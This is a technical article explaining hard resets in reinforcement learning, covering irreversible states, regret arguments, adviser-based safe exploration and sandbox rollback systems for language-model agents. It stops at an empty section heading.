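# Hard environment resets as a safety mechanism in reinforcement learning, and the cost of relying on them

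## What a hard reset is

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. A hard reset is an outside intervention that returns the program's environment to a starting state. A technician performs one by picking a dropped part off the floor and putting it back in front of a robot, and a line of code performs one by restarting a simulation. Learning takes many trials, and most training routines are written on the assumption that a hard reset is available whenever one is needed. Hard resets also serve as a safety mechanism, because they let training continue after the program has trapped itself or broken something. Since the same resets are used both to start new trials and to recover from failures, a training run can depend on them for recovery without anyone having planned it.

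### The vocabulary, with a puck

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. For example, an agent might control a robot arm that has to push a puck to a marked goal on a table. The state is the situation at one instant, here the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the puck. An action is what the agent does in one time step, here a set of motor torques. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward.

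The puck task is a standard one, available as *Pusher* in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated training tasks. The arm has seven joints, and each action applies a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres to every joint for a twentieth of a second. The agent observes 23 numbers describing the joints and the positions of the fingertip, puck and goal. The reward at each step is minus the distance from puck to goal, minus half the distance from fingertip to puck, minus a small penalty for large torques. The reward is never positive, so the agent does best by getting the puck to the goal quickly and with small torques.

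A single reward says little about a push, since an awkward nudge now may set up a good one later. The agent therefore maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route has the higher value. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 suits a horizon of about 100 steps, or five seconds of pushing.

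The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Suppose the puck is near the edge of the table. The arm can push it gently inward or hard outward, and the Q-values of these two actions differ greatly. If the hard push sends the puck to the floor, where it comes to rest a metre from the goal, the distance term subtracts 1 from the reward at every step from then on, whatever the arm does. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent with accurate Q-values would avoid that push, but an untrained agent doesn't have them yet and will eventually try it.

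An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. The initial state distribution, often written ρ, gives the possible starting states and their probabilities. In the simulated task, the arm always starts in the same pose, with tiny random joint speeds, and the program places the puck at random in a rectangle of 30 by 40 centimetres, drawing again if it lands within 17 centimetres of the goal. Episodic training runs many episodes in sequence, with a hard reset before each. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard theory assumes one can draw a new starting state at will, and that typical implementations do so thousands or millions of times.

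### The intervention itself

Sharma and colleagues also offer a compact way to write resets into the mathematics. Let p(· | s, a) be the ordinary physics: the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s. With occasional interventions the physics becomes

p̃(· | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·)

At each step, the environment runs as usual with probability 1 − ε and jumps to a fresh starting state with probability ε, so a reset comes every 1/ε steps on average. Episodic training usually resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.01 and 0.001. The agent has no influence on resets. For example, a reset can return a puck from the floor to the table regardless of what the arm does.

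In the definition, "outside" means outside the agent, so the intervention need not come from a human. A tilting tray that rolls the puck back to its start performs a hard reset, and so does a simulator that restores a saved snapshot. In software, the intervention is a single command. According to Gymnasium's *Env* documentation, reset() returns the environment to an initial state, and a program must call it before the first step. A second robot can also perform the reset. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) cites a system in which a robotic teacher supplies resets, rewards and safety support to a humanoid robot as it learns.

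A reset can also be hard regardless of who requests it. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can call a supervisor, for instance after a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The supervisor moves the object, so this is a hard reset even though the agent requested it.

A hard reset changes the environment but does not change the learned policy, so it differs from resetting the weights of the agent's neural network.

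### What it is easily confused with

The end of an episode marks where one stretch of experience stops, and it doesn't require any object to move. In *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms that put objects on receptacles, each task lasts 80 steps, and the next can begin with the objects wherever the last one left them. The scene returns to a starting layout only every 320 or 2,560 steps, after 4 or 32 tasks. Conversely, in *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the paper whose use of "hard reset" this terminology follows, a simulated arm can knock the puck out of its workspace without ending the episode. The arm keeps moving, with nothing to push, until a hard reset brings the puck back.

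Older software encouraged the confusion. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported the end of an episode with one signal, "done". According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post from Gymnasium's maintainers at the Farama Foundation, that signal indicated only that the environment needed resetting. Gym gave the reason in a separate field, which many implementations ignored.

A time limit determines when an episode stops. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* now distinguishes termination, where the episode ends for a reason within the task, such as success or a robot falling over, from truncation, where something outside the task cuts it off, such as a time limit or a robot straying out of bounds. Learning algorithms have to treat the two differently when they estimate values. The simulated puck task never terminates, and by default every episode stops at step 100. Pardo, Tavakoli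 and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that designers cut short tasks with no natural end because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. The time limit is the same wherever the puck is, so if the puck goes out of reach at step 5, the arm spends 95 steps without it, but if it goes at step 99, the reset follows almost at once.

A reset policy lets the agent restore the starting state by its own actions. Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies together. The forward policy pushes the puck to the goal, and the reset policy, which earns reward for bringing the puck close to its starting place, pushes it back. The reset policy can also stop the forward policy before a push that it probably could not undo, which they call an early abort. Their algorithm uses a hard reset only after a set number of consecutive reset attempts fail.

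Programmers or programs can also write a reset policy in advance. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routines that a robot then runs. To reset the task of inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, the robot locates the board and the slot by camera, grips the card, checks the grip by torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. Wu and colleagues return the arm to a fixed pose between tasks but leave the objects where they are, which restores only the robot's own part of the starting state. Learned and programmed routines all work through the robot's own motors, so they fail when an object such as a puck is on the floor beyond the arm's reach.

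A safety filter acts earlier than any of these, before the harm occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two arrangements. The filter can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, if the agent chooses the hard outward push, the filter has the arm make another movement instead, and the puck stays on the table.

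Such a filter has to predict danger before the agent acts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its filters for small grid worlds, including a slippery cliff with lava, by using a model of the world to compute how risky each action is in each state. The filter then blocks actions according to a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. A hard reset needs no model of the danger, because a person or sensor only has to detect that the puck is on the floor. But the reset happens after the puck has fallen, so it would not save something fragile, such as a wine glass, from breaking.

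### Routine resets and rescue resets

A routine reset starts a new attempt when the agent could have continued, because a fresh start is more useful for learning. A rescue reset takes the environment out of an irreversible state, one from which the agent cannot return to a starting state through its own actions.

Some tasks need resets only to give the agent repeated practice. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to swing a hanging ball up into a cup, a task in which every move is reversible. Without any resets, the agent caught the ball once and then collected the maximum reward by keeping it there. It got no further practice, and it could not make the catch when they tested it with the ball hanging below the cup. An agent that got a hard reset after every episode learned the task. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that even where resets between attempts are easy, people still have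 to step in when the robot or the environment breaks.

With the puck, the same intervention serves as both a routine reset and a rescue. Suppose the arm makes three attempts of 100 steps each. In the first, the puck reaches the goal. In the second, it stops ten centimetres short, where the arm could still have pushed it to the goal. In the third, it flies off the table at step 30, and the arm moves uselessly for the remaining 70 steps. After each attempt, the same command returns the puck to its starting rectangle. Only the third reset was a rescue, but all three look the same in the log.

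The number of resets does not show how many of them rescued a lost puck. Over 1,000 such attempts, an arm that never loses the puck and an arm that loses it 400 times both receive 1,000 resets. Their rewards differ, but a low reward could also mean that the arm barely touched the puck. To find the rescues, one must record where the puck was just before each reset, and simulators can make that position easy to miss. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes how Gymnasium handles many copies of a task running in parallel. In one mode, the software resets a finished copy within the same step, so the observation it returns already belongs to the next attempt. It puts the last observation of the old attempt, with the puck out of reach, in a separate field that some training code never needs to read.

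The formula of Sharma and colleagues has the same limitation. Its ε is the same in every state, whether the puck is in the middle of the table or on the floor. The formula therefore describes scheduled resets, but not rescues, which would need an ε that jumps when the puck falls.

Wu and colleagues tested resets that depend on the state of the environment. They first fine-tuned SpatialVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, with a scheduled reset only every 2,560 steps. Success peaked after each reset, then fell as the objects scattered and eventually moved out of the arm's reach. The trained model succeeded at 14% of tasks. They then added a scripted check between tasks, which triggered a reset if any object had fallen off the table or lay outside the workspace. Success rose to 64%, close to the 65% the model had reached in an earlier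 comparison where the environment was reset before every task.

The state-triggered resets still came out ahead when each method was given 1,000 resets, so the check's benefit did not come only from adding resets. A version with only rescues and no scheduled resets also kept improving. In this simulated setting, much of the benefit of resetting before every task therefore seems to have come from rescue, which the 65% figure alone would not have shown. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of rescue, because every rescue also returned the objects to familiar positions, which made the arm's next attempt easier.

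## Irreversible states and why learning by trial and error needs rescue

A fallen puck needs rescuing only because the arm can't pick it up. If the arm could reach the floor, each fall would only waste some time, and a long enough training run could make up for any number of falls. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always recover from its mistakes in this way. A short proof shows that without this assumption or a hard reset, no method of pure trial and error can guarantee good results in every environment it might encounter.

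### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task, consisting of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.) The ball-and-cup task, whose moves are reversible, is ergodic, but the puck task isn't.

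Ergodicity matters because many learning algorithms with proven guarantees explore by adding a bonus to the reward of actions they have rarely tried. R-MAX, a well-known example, sets the bonus for a poorly known action equal to the highest reward in the task. This is a sound way to explore an ergodic environment, but on the puck table it gives the agent a bonus for knocking the puck off the edge.

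In place of the assumption, Moldovan and Abbeel propose a rule: explore only in ways that keep a way back. The user picks a safety level δ, such as 0.98. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment T, a return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ:

there is a π_r such that Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π_r) ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, S_T is the state at the moment of recall, and π_r is the return policy. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. A robot helicopter that learns to fly under this rule can land safely with probability δ whenever the experimenter ends the flight.

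Three simpler rules for avoiding irreversible states fail. Forbidding a list of dangerous states and actions is not enough, because an action can be harmless once and fatal when repeated, so safety depends on the whole policy. Requiring only that a way back exists in every environment the agent considers possible is not enough either. If the way back is to the left in half of those environments and upward in the other half, an agent that can't tell them apart has no return policy to rely on. Merging the possible environments into a single average can hide the risk of getting stuck. If a ramp either always holds a robot's weight or never does, with equal odds, then in the average model it holds on half of all attempts, and a robot that keeps trying is sure to get up it. In reality, the robot has an even chance of staying at the bottom permanently.

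Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average model, with a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. An unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. A version without the uncertainty penalty, with δ at 0.98, did as badly as the unrestricted explorer.

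Caution helped the rover explore because nobody could pull it out of the crater. But the rover also started with a satellite map and exact figures for the slopes it could climb. Without such information, an agent cannot tell whether its first step will be harmless or fatal.

### The two-door argument

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors and has to open one at every step. The left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 0.5 and opens back into the hall. The right door locks permanently behind the agent, and the room behind it gives a reward of 1 at every step in the good world and 0 at every step in the bad world. Regret is the difference between the total reward the best policy for a given world would earn and the total the agent earns. Over T steps, the best policy earns T in the good world by going right at once, and 0.5T in the bad world by always going left.

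The argument assumes that the two worlds produce identical observations until the right door opens, and that the agent starts with no information about which world is real and nobody tells it. It also assumes that going through the right door is irreversible, and that regret counts every step from the beginning, so early losses remain in the total.

Since the observations are the same in both worlds, an agent that opens the right door at step k in one world opens it at step k in the other. In the good world, it has then earned 0.5 instead of 1 for k − 1 steps. In the bad world, it earns 0 instead of 0.5 for the remaining T − k + 1 steps. Adding the two gives

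regret in the good world + regret in the bad world = 0.5(k − 1) + 0.5(T − k + 1) = 0.5T

The k cancels, so the timing of the choice only moves the loss from one world to the other. With T = 1,000:

| When the agent opens the right door | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Step 101 | 50 | 450 |
| Step 501 | 250 | 250 |
| Never | 500 | 0 |

An agent that chooses at random only mixes these rows, so every learner has an expected regret of at least 250 in one of the worlds. Waiting doesn't help, because the left room contains no clue about the right door. Total regret is proportional to T, so longer training increases the worst case.

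A hard reset makes the door reversible. Suppose an outside program returns the agent to the hall every 100 steps. The agent can then open the right door in its first episode without being trapped for good. This adds no regret in the good world and 50 in the bad world, where the agent goes left in every later episode. Its regret over 100,000 steps is therefore at most 50, compared with at least 25,000 in one of the worlds without resets. If the door led to the trap only some of the time, the agent would need several falls to estimate the odds, but each fall would still affect only one episode.

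This limit holds only if the damage from a single step is bounded. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a setting in which each round presents a new situation, independent of the agent's earlier actions, as if a hard reset followed every action. The agent can commit to an existing policy, which risks a loss of any size, or abstain for a reward of zero. They prove that if situations are, on average, infinitely far from the familiar ones, there are rewards under which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Real damage is finite, so the infinite regret is an artefact of the model, but a reset still comes too late to undo the loss, as with the broken wine glass.

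### Traps and regret

An irreversible step can be harmless, as breaking the seal on a carton usually is. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the word "trap" for a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Her version of the two-door argument is starker because no option is known in advance to be safe. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and a mirrored environment swaps the two. Without prior information, every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of the two environments.

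Many papers nonetheless prove that regret grows more slowly than time. According to Kosoy, the two standard ways to do this are to assume that the environment has no traps or to adopt episodic learning. Episodic learning can mean ordinary episodic training, with hard resets. It can also mean measuring regret differently, by comparing the agent in each episode with the best it could have done from wherever earlier episodes left it. An agent locked in the bad room then has no further regret, since nothing it could do there would earn more.

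Algorithms with these guarantees typically explore at random for a while. Kosoy points out that those designed for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. So such a guarantee for a task with traps depends on either the reset or the lenient accounting.

One could try asking for less. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that only have to act optimally in the long run, judged from wherever they end up. An agent in a trap passes this test. Their theorem for the strong version of the test has three assumptions:

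- The agent passes in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.
- Nobody restarts the environment.
- The real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible.

It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the power to destroy itself, a loss called incapacitation.

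The proof begins by supposing that the agent gives up on some course of action after trying it 100 times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has observed but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up. By the same reasoning, it never stops trying any course of action, including those that might destroy it. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

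The theorem's relevance to actual robots is debatable. Incapacitation is a broad category, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. The theorem also covers only agents with an extreme guarantee of long-run optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, lacks this guarantee and may stop exploring once the expected gain no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable, so their result counts mainly against long-run optimality as a standard of success. An agent that leaves some options permanently unexplored can avoid incapacitation, but it may miss what those options offer.

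### What it costs to need less rescue

The two-door argument can fail if the agent has another source of information about the right-hand door, such as prior knowledge. But prior knowledge removes the need for rescue only if it practically rules out the bad world. Suppose the agent starts with a probability p that the world is good. Opening the right-hand door at once yields an average reward of pT, and staying with the left-hand door yields 0.5T, so an agent that maximises expected reward opens the right-hand door whenever p exceeds 0.5. At p = 0.6, this agent ends up in the trap 40% of the time.

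*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) surveys earlier theory. In some of this work, the agent is told exactly which actions are catastrophic. In other work, the agent is reset periodically even though it has a policy that is certain to be safe.

The abstaining agent of Liaw and Plaut needs only a policy that does well in familiar situations, a safe way to do nothing, and rewards that vary gradually across situations. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than time. But the agent learns nothing by abstaining. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows this slowly, and the agent can only keep abstaining. The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

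Demonstrations have a similar gap. An agent that copies someone who always takes the left door stays safe, but it never learns whether the right door is better. It could learn this from recordings of people or robots going through the right door, but they would have had to face any danger behind it.

In a simulator, an agent can repeatedly try an action that would be irreversible in reality, because a hard reset is easy in software. But the simulated action must have the same consequences as the real one. Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, where a simulation may not capture every detail.

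A model that an agent learns from recordings can fail to predict a trap even when the recordings show it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, November 2026) examines planners that choose actions by predicting their results. The models are usually trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. In the paper's example, a direct path to a goal takes 10 steps over thin ice. Half the time the agent falls through and loses the rest of a 50-step episode, so the path takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average. A detour takes 20. But the planner chooses the ice, because the average of crossing and falling is a position in between, which matches neither outcome and shows no fall.

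They turn this into a theorem with the same structure as the two-door argument. Two environments have identical average outcomes, but the crossing is safe in one and ends in an irreversible state with probability p in the other. A planner that knows the dynamics only through these averages has to act the same way in both. If the episode lasts L steps and a successful crossing takes T steps, which is more than the planner looks ahead, its combined loss across the two environments is at least p(L − T)/2 steps, rounded down. With the numbers for the ice, that is 10 steps. Averaging removes the danger from the model, as it did for the ramp in Moldovan and Abbeel's warning, though here the average is over outcomes within one world rather than over different possible worlds.

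To address this, Chowdhury and colleagues sample eight possible futures for each plan and score them by the expected time to the goal. On a simulated ice task, a planner with one predicted future reached the goal in 77.5% of attempts, and every planner with several futures reached it in at least 96.5%. Averaged over nine tasks, their full method succeeded 66.8% of the time, against 53.6% with one future. However, it succeeded in only 13.5% of attempts at pushing a block around a pit, while an existing planner that pushed straight across succeeded in 37.5%. The safe route was longer than the new planner could look ahead.

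The method also needs no labels to learn which outcomes are irreversible, because no recording shows an agent recovering from one. The recordings must include agents reaching such outcomes, but here this happened in simulation, where it did no harm.

### Asking an adviser

Kosoy drops the remaining premise, that nobody tells the agent anything, by letting the agent hand any step over to an adviser, watch what the adviser does, and learn from it. Her theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, where each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser's habits. It also assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and takes the best long-run action with at least some minimum probability ε. The agent takes an action by itself only if the adviser might have taken it under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out.

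In the hall, suppose ε is 0.1. If the right door were good, the adviser would open it more than one time in ten, so the chance of the adviser going left on 44 delegated steps in a row would be below 1%. After seeing 44 such steps, the agent can settle on the left door without ever trying the right one.

If the agent plans over a horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, Kosoy's bound on regret grows as h to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as h to the power 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, this gives a regret bound of 1,000 and 10 delegations. Both figures leave out constant factors, which rise steeply with the number of hypotheses.

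Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finite lists. Their agent, Mentee, defers to an adviser more often when the expected information gain is higher. In the long run it performs at least as well as the adviser and almost never defers. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells where falling into a trap meant losing 30 points per step forever, with an adviser that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and outscored both its adviser and three agents built for long-run optimality. The guarantee makes only its exploration safe, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

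Asking an adviser for help doesn't reliably prevent catastrophe if advice doesn't transfer between situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that if an agent asks less and less often, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the adviser is perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where advice about one reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risk from each guess accumulates.

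Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two assumptions. The first is that the adviser's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The second, which they call local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent then follows its own judgement in familiar situations and asks for advice in unfamiliar ones. As the time horizon grows, the agent's extra risk relative to the adviser shrinks to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

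The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in environments with infinitely many states, some of them irreversible, and no resets. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the adviser, so the guarantee is weak if the adviser is poor. Their bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if one number describes the state, and about 750,000 if it takes 23 numbers, as many as the arm observes in the puck task.

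## What a reset restores and what it leaves changed

In the two-door example, the reset put the agent back in the same hall every time, but real resets restore only part of the world. Relying on them for safety therefore requires a containment assumption, that the reset restores everything the agent altered.

Split the state of the world into a part x, which the reset overwrites, and a remainder y, which it doesn't touch. A reset then does this:

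(x, y) → (x₀, y), with x₀ drawn from ρ

For a puck on a real table, x is the puck's position and the arm's pose, while y includes the scratches on the table and everything else in the building. The containment assumption holds if the agent never changes y, or changes it only in ways that don't matter.

Even a small permanent change can cancel the benefit of resetting. Suppose that opening the right door in the bad world also lowers the left room's reward from 0.5 to 0.49, and that resets don't undo this. The agent opens the door once and goes left in every later episode. Over 100,000 steps, it loses 50 in the first episode, as before, and then another 0.01 × 99,900 = 999. The loss again grows in proportion to time, so by Kosoy's definition the door leads to a trap despite the resets.

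### Six cases, from a simulator to a sent message

A simulator is the easiest environment to reset. The state of the simulated puck task is a short list of numbers, and the reset command overwrites all of them. The random number generator usually keeps running, which designers want because it gives the puck a new position each time.

When a technician resets a real puck by hand, it ends up in roughly the right place, but the motors stay warm and the table stays scuffed. These changes are too small to matter over one episode, so the assumption that a reset restores the starting conditions is nearly true.

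Each hard push wears the motor's gears slightly, and returning the puck to its starting position doesn't undo the wear. After enough episodes, the wear adds up, so the same command produces a different movement and the lab has to pay for a repair.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents that use software tools. It distinguishes restoration, which brings back the earlier state, from compensation, which leaves a limited difference that the person responsible accepts. The distinction also applies to a broken glass, which can be replaced but not restored. An identical glass from the same box is good enough compensation for the next training episode, but the owner now has one glass fewer, and the replacement does not help anyone cut by the broken one.

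A deleted file in a container looks much easier. (A container is an isolated set of files and programs on a shared computer.) Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full, or a version history holds it.
- Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

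A container passes all three tests if its operator saved a snapshot before the deletion and nothing has left the container since. It fails the first if the deleted file was on a shared disk that the snapshot didn't cover.

A successful restoration can also erase later work by others. In one of their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let another writer change it afterwards in some runs, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. A merge, which compared the saved copy with both later versions, kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. This problem can arise in a shared workspace, but not in a training sandbox with one agent and no other users.

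A message sent to a real website fails the third condition as soon as someone reads it, because deleting the message would not make the reader forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put intended delivery to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even where a delete button exists.

How hard an action is to undo depends more on where its effects end up than on how drastic it is. A reset can fully restore an entire disk wiped inside a container, but it can't take back even one sentence sent to a stranger.

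### Files and running programs

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that do tasks such as repairing software. The model writes a command, a sandbox executes it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Training typically scores many attempts at a task from the same starting state, so the sandbox needs a routine reset for every attempt.

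*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that when agents only handled text, returning to an earlier state took almost no work, because the software just deleted the end of the conversation. A command that removes a file or installs a package changes the sandbox itself, and editing the conversation doesn't reverse that.

The sandbox has two kinds of state. The file system holds the documents, code and installed packages. The process state is what the running programs hold in memory, including which files they have open. Suppose an agent changes a setting in a file and starts a web server, which reads the setting into memory. If a reset restores only the files, the disk has the old setting while the server still uses the new one. An agent that then tests the server will attribute its behavior to the wrong setting. If the reset restores only the programs, they resume with outdated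 information in memory about files that have since changed.

Partial resets of this kind are common. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands use Git, a tool that tracks versions of source code, to reset their files but not the running programs.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, a system for recovering from failures during training, add a third component, the text that the model has read and written so far. They define a consistent recovery point as

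Pₖ = (Lₖ, Fₖ, Rₖ)

where L is the model's text, F is the file system and R is the state of the running programs. The index k marks an action boundary, a moment when one action has finished and the next has not begun. A recovery point is ready for use only once the system has captured F and R at the same boundary and linked them to the matching L. A log of the conversation preserves only L. Git preserves part of F, and CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running programs, preserves only R.

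An inconsistent recovery can teach the model something false. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into a training run with a probability of 0.5%. Because each attempt has many steps, the faults affected about 9% of attempts and visibly altered the validation curves. In one example, a memory failure in the infrastructure looked to the model like ordinary task output. The model started to deal with a memory problem that the task didn't have, and the real bug stayed hidden.

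Running the interrupted action again is risky too, since the system may be unable to determine whether it already took effect. Restarting the whole attempt is safe but slow, because the median attempt took 461 seconds. Belayer instead returns to the last consistent point, and it recovered from sandbox failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the baseline.

Zhou and colleagues' design also explicitly assumes containment. They guarantee recovery only for sandboxes that block all writes to the outside. If the agent can change a remote service or a folder on the host computer, the guarantee does not apply.

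### How long a restore takes

Dong and colleagues measured six ways of saving and restoring both kinds of state. The agents were repairing software in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. They explored a tree of possible repairs and returned to earlier branches, with about 28 restores per run. The table gives the average time per operation in milliseconds.

| Method | What it does | Save | Restore |
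|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and replay | Copies the files, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | Saves changes to a virtual machine's memory and disk | 648 | 2,568 |
| CubeSandbox | Saves changes to a virtual machine's memory and disk | 840 | 644 |
| CRIU with file copies | Saves the agent's process and copies its files | 568 | 610 |
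| E2B | Saves changes to a virtual machine's memory and disk | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | Saves changes to the files and clones the agent's process | 10.8 | 1.9 |

Copying the files takes up only 4% of the 14-second restore. The rest goes to restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its earlier commands.

DeltaBox is faster because, on average, only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file system change between one step and the next. To save the files, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top, where all later edits go. To restore them, it switches back to the older stack of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, which it clones to restore it. The clone shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. If the system has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it loads a saved version instead, which takes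 9.3 milliseconds. In either case, the restored agent receives no command until the matching files are in place.

DeltaBox saves the environment's state while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving causes no noticeable delay. Over whole runs, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time that the model and its actions took, compared with 64–86% for E2B and 74–104% for CubeSandbox.

The difference also matters in training, where expensive processors sit idle while the sandboxes start. For batches of 16 and 64 attempts, Dong and colleagues calculate that the processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. At these speeds, it is practical for developers to undo every mistake, but the figures don't show whether agents trained this way become careless.

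DeltaBox is the fastest method in the table partly because it restores less. E2B and CubeSandbox restore an entire virtual machine, and most of their restore time goes to waiting for the agent inside it to respond. DeltaBox keeps the machine running and lets several attempts share it. Those attempts also share the core of the operating system and any files outside the task's own folder, and DeltaBox saves neither. If a command changed one of those files, the change would survive the rollback and could affect the other attempts. DeltaBox therefore relies on a narrower version of the containment assumption than the virtual machines do.

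### Restoring the world but keeping the memory

A hard reset does not erase what a robot's policy has learned, so the robot can benefit from a failed attempt. A language-model agent that is not being trained has fixed weights, so its only record of the attempt is the text in its context. If the reset also returns that text to its earlier state, the agent faces the same situation with the same information and may well make the same mistake.

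*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets some information survive a reset. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. Software outside the agent then restores the files and text from that checkpoint and inserts the note, so this is still a hard reset.

AgentRewind was tested on 82 long engineering tasks with two models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. It completed more tasks than three alternatives: carrying on from the damaged state, starting over with notes from earlier attempts, and having another model veto unsafe actions. Carrying on stopped producing gains earliest, which suggests that some damage was too hard to repair from that state. Starting over with notes completed more tasks than carrying on.

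AgentRewind probably did better than starting over because it let the agent choose when to go back and how far, so the agent could keep the work that was still good. Both methods kept notes, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of memory.

Keeping all of the agent's memory through a reset would cause a different problem, because some of it would no longer be true. Suppose an agent installs a package, finds that it conflicts with the project, and goes back to a point before the installation. Remembering the conflict is still useful, but if the agent also believes the package is still installed, it may misread later errors.

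*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around this difference. The agent's lasting memory has four parts: the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an explanation of the latest failure. It deliberately excludes any description of the current state, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint. The agent should treat any observation that depended on an undone action as historical and check it again.

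To decide how far to go back, the method also looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible. Across three benchmarks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over comparison methods. A language model writes the memory, though, and can mistake a temporary fact for a general one.

### Effects outside the sandbox

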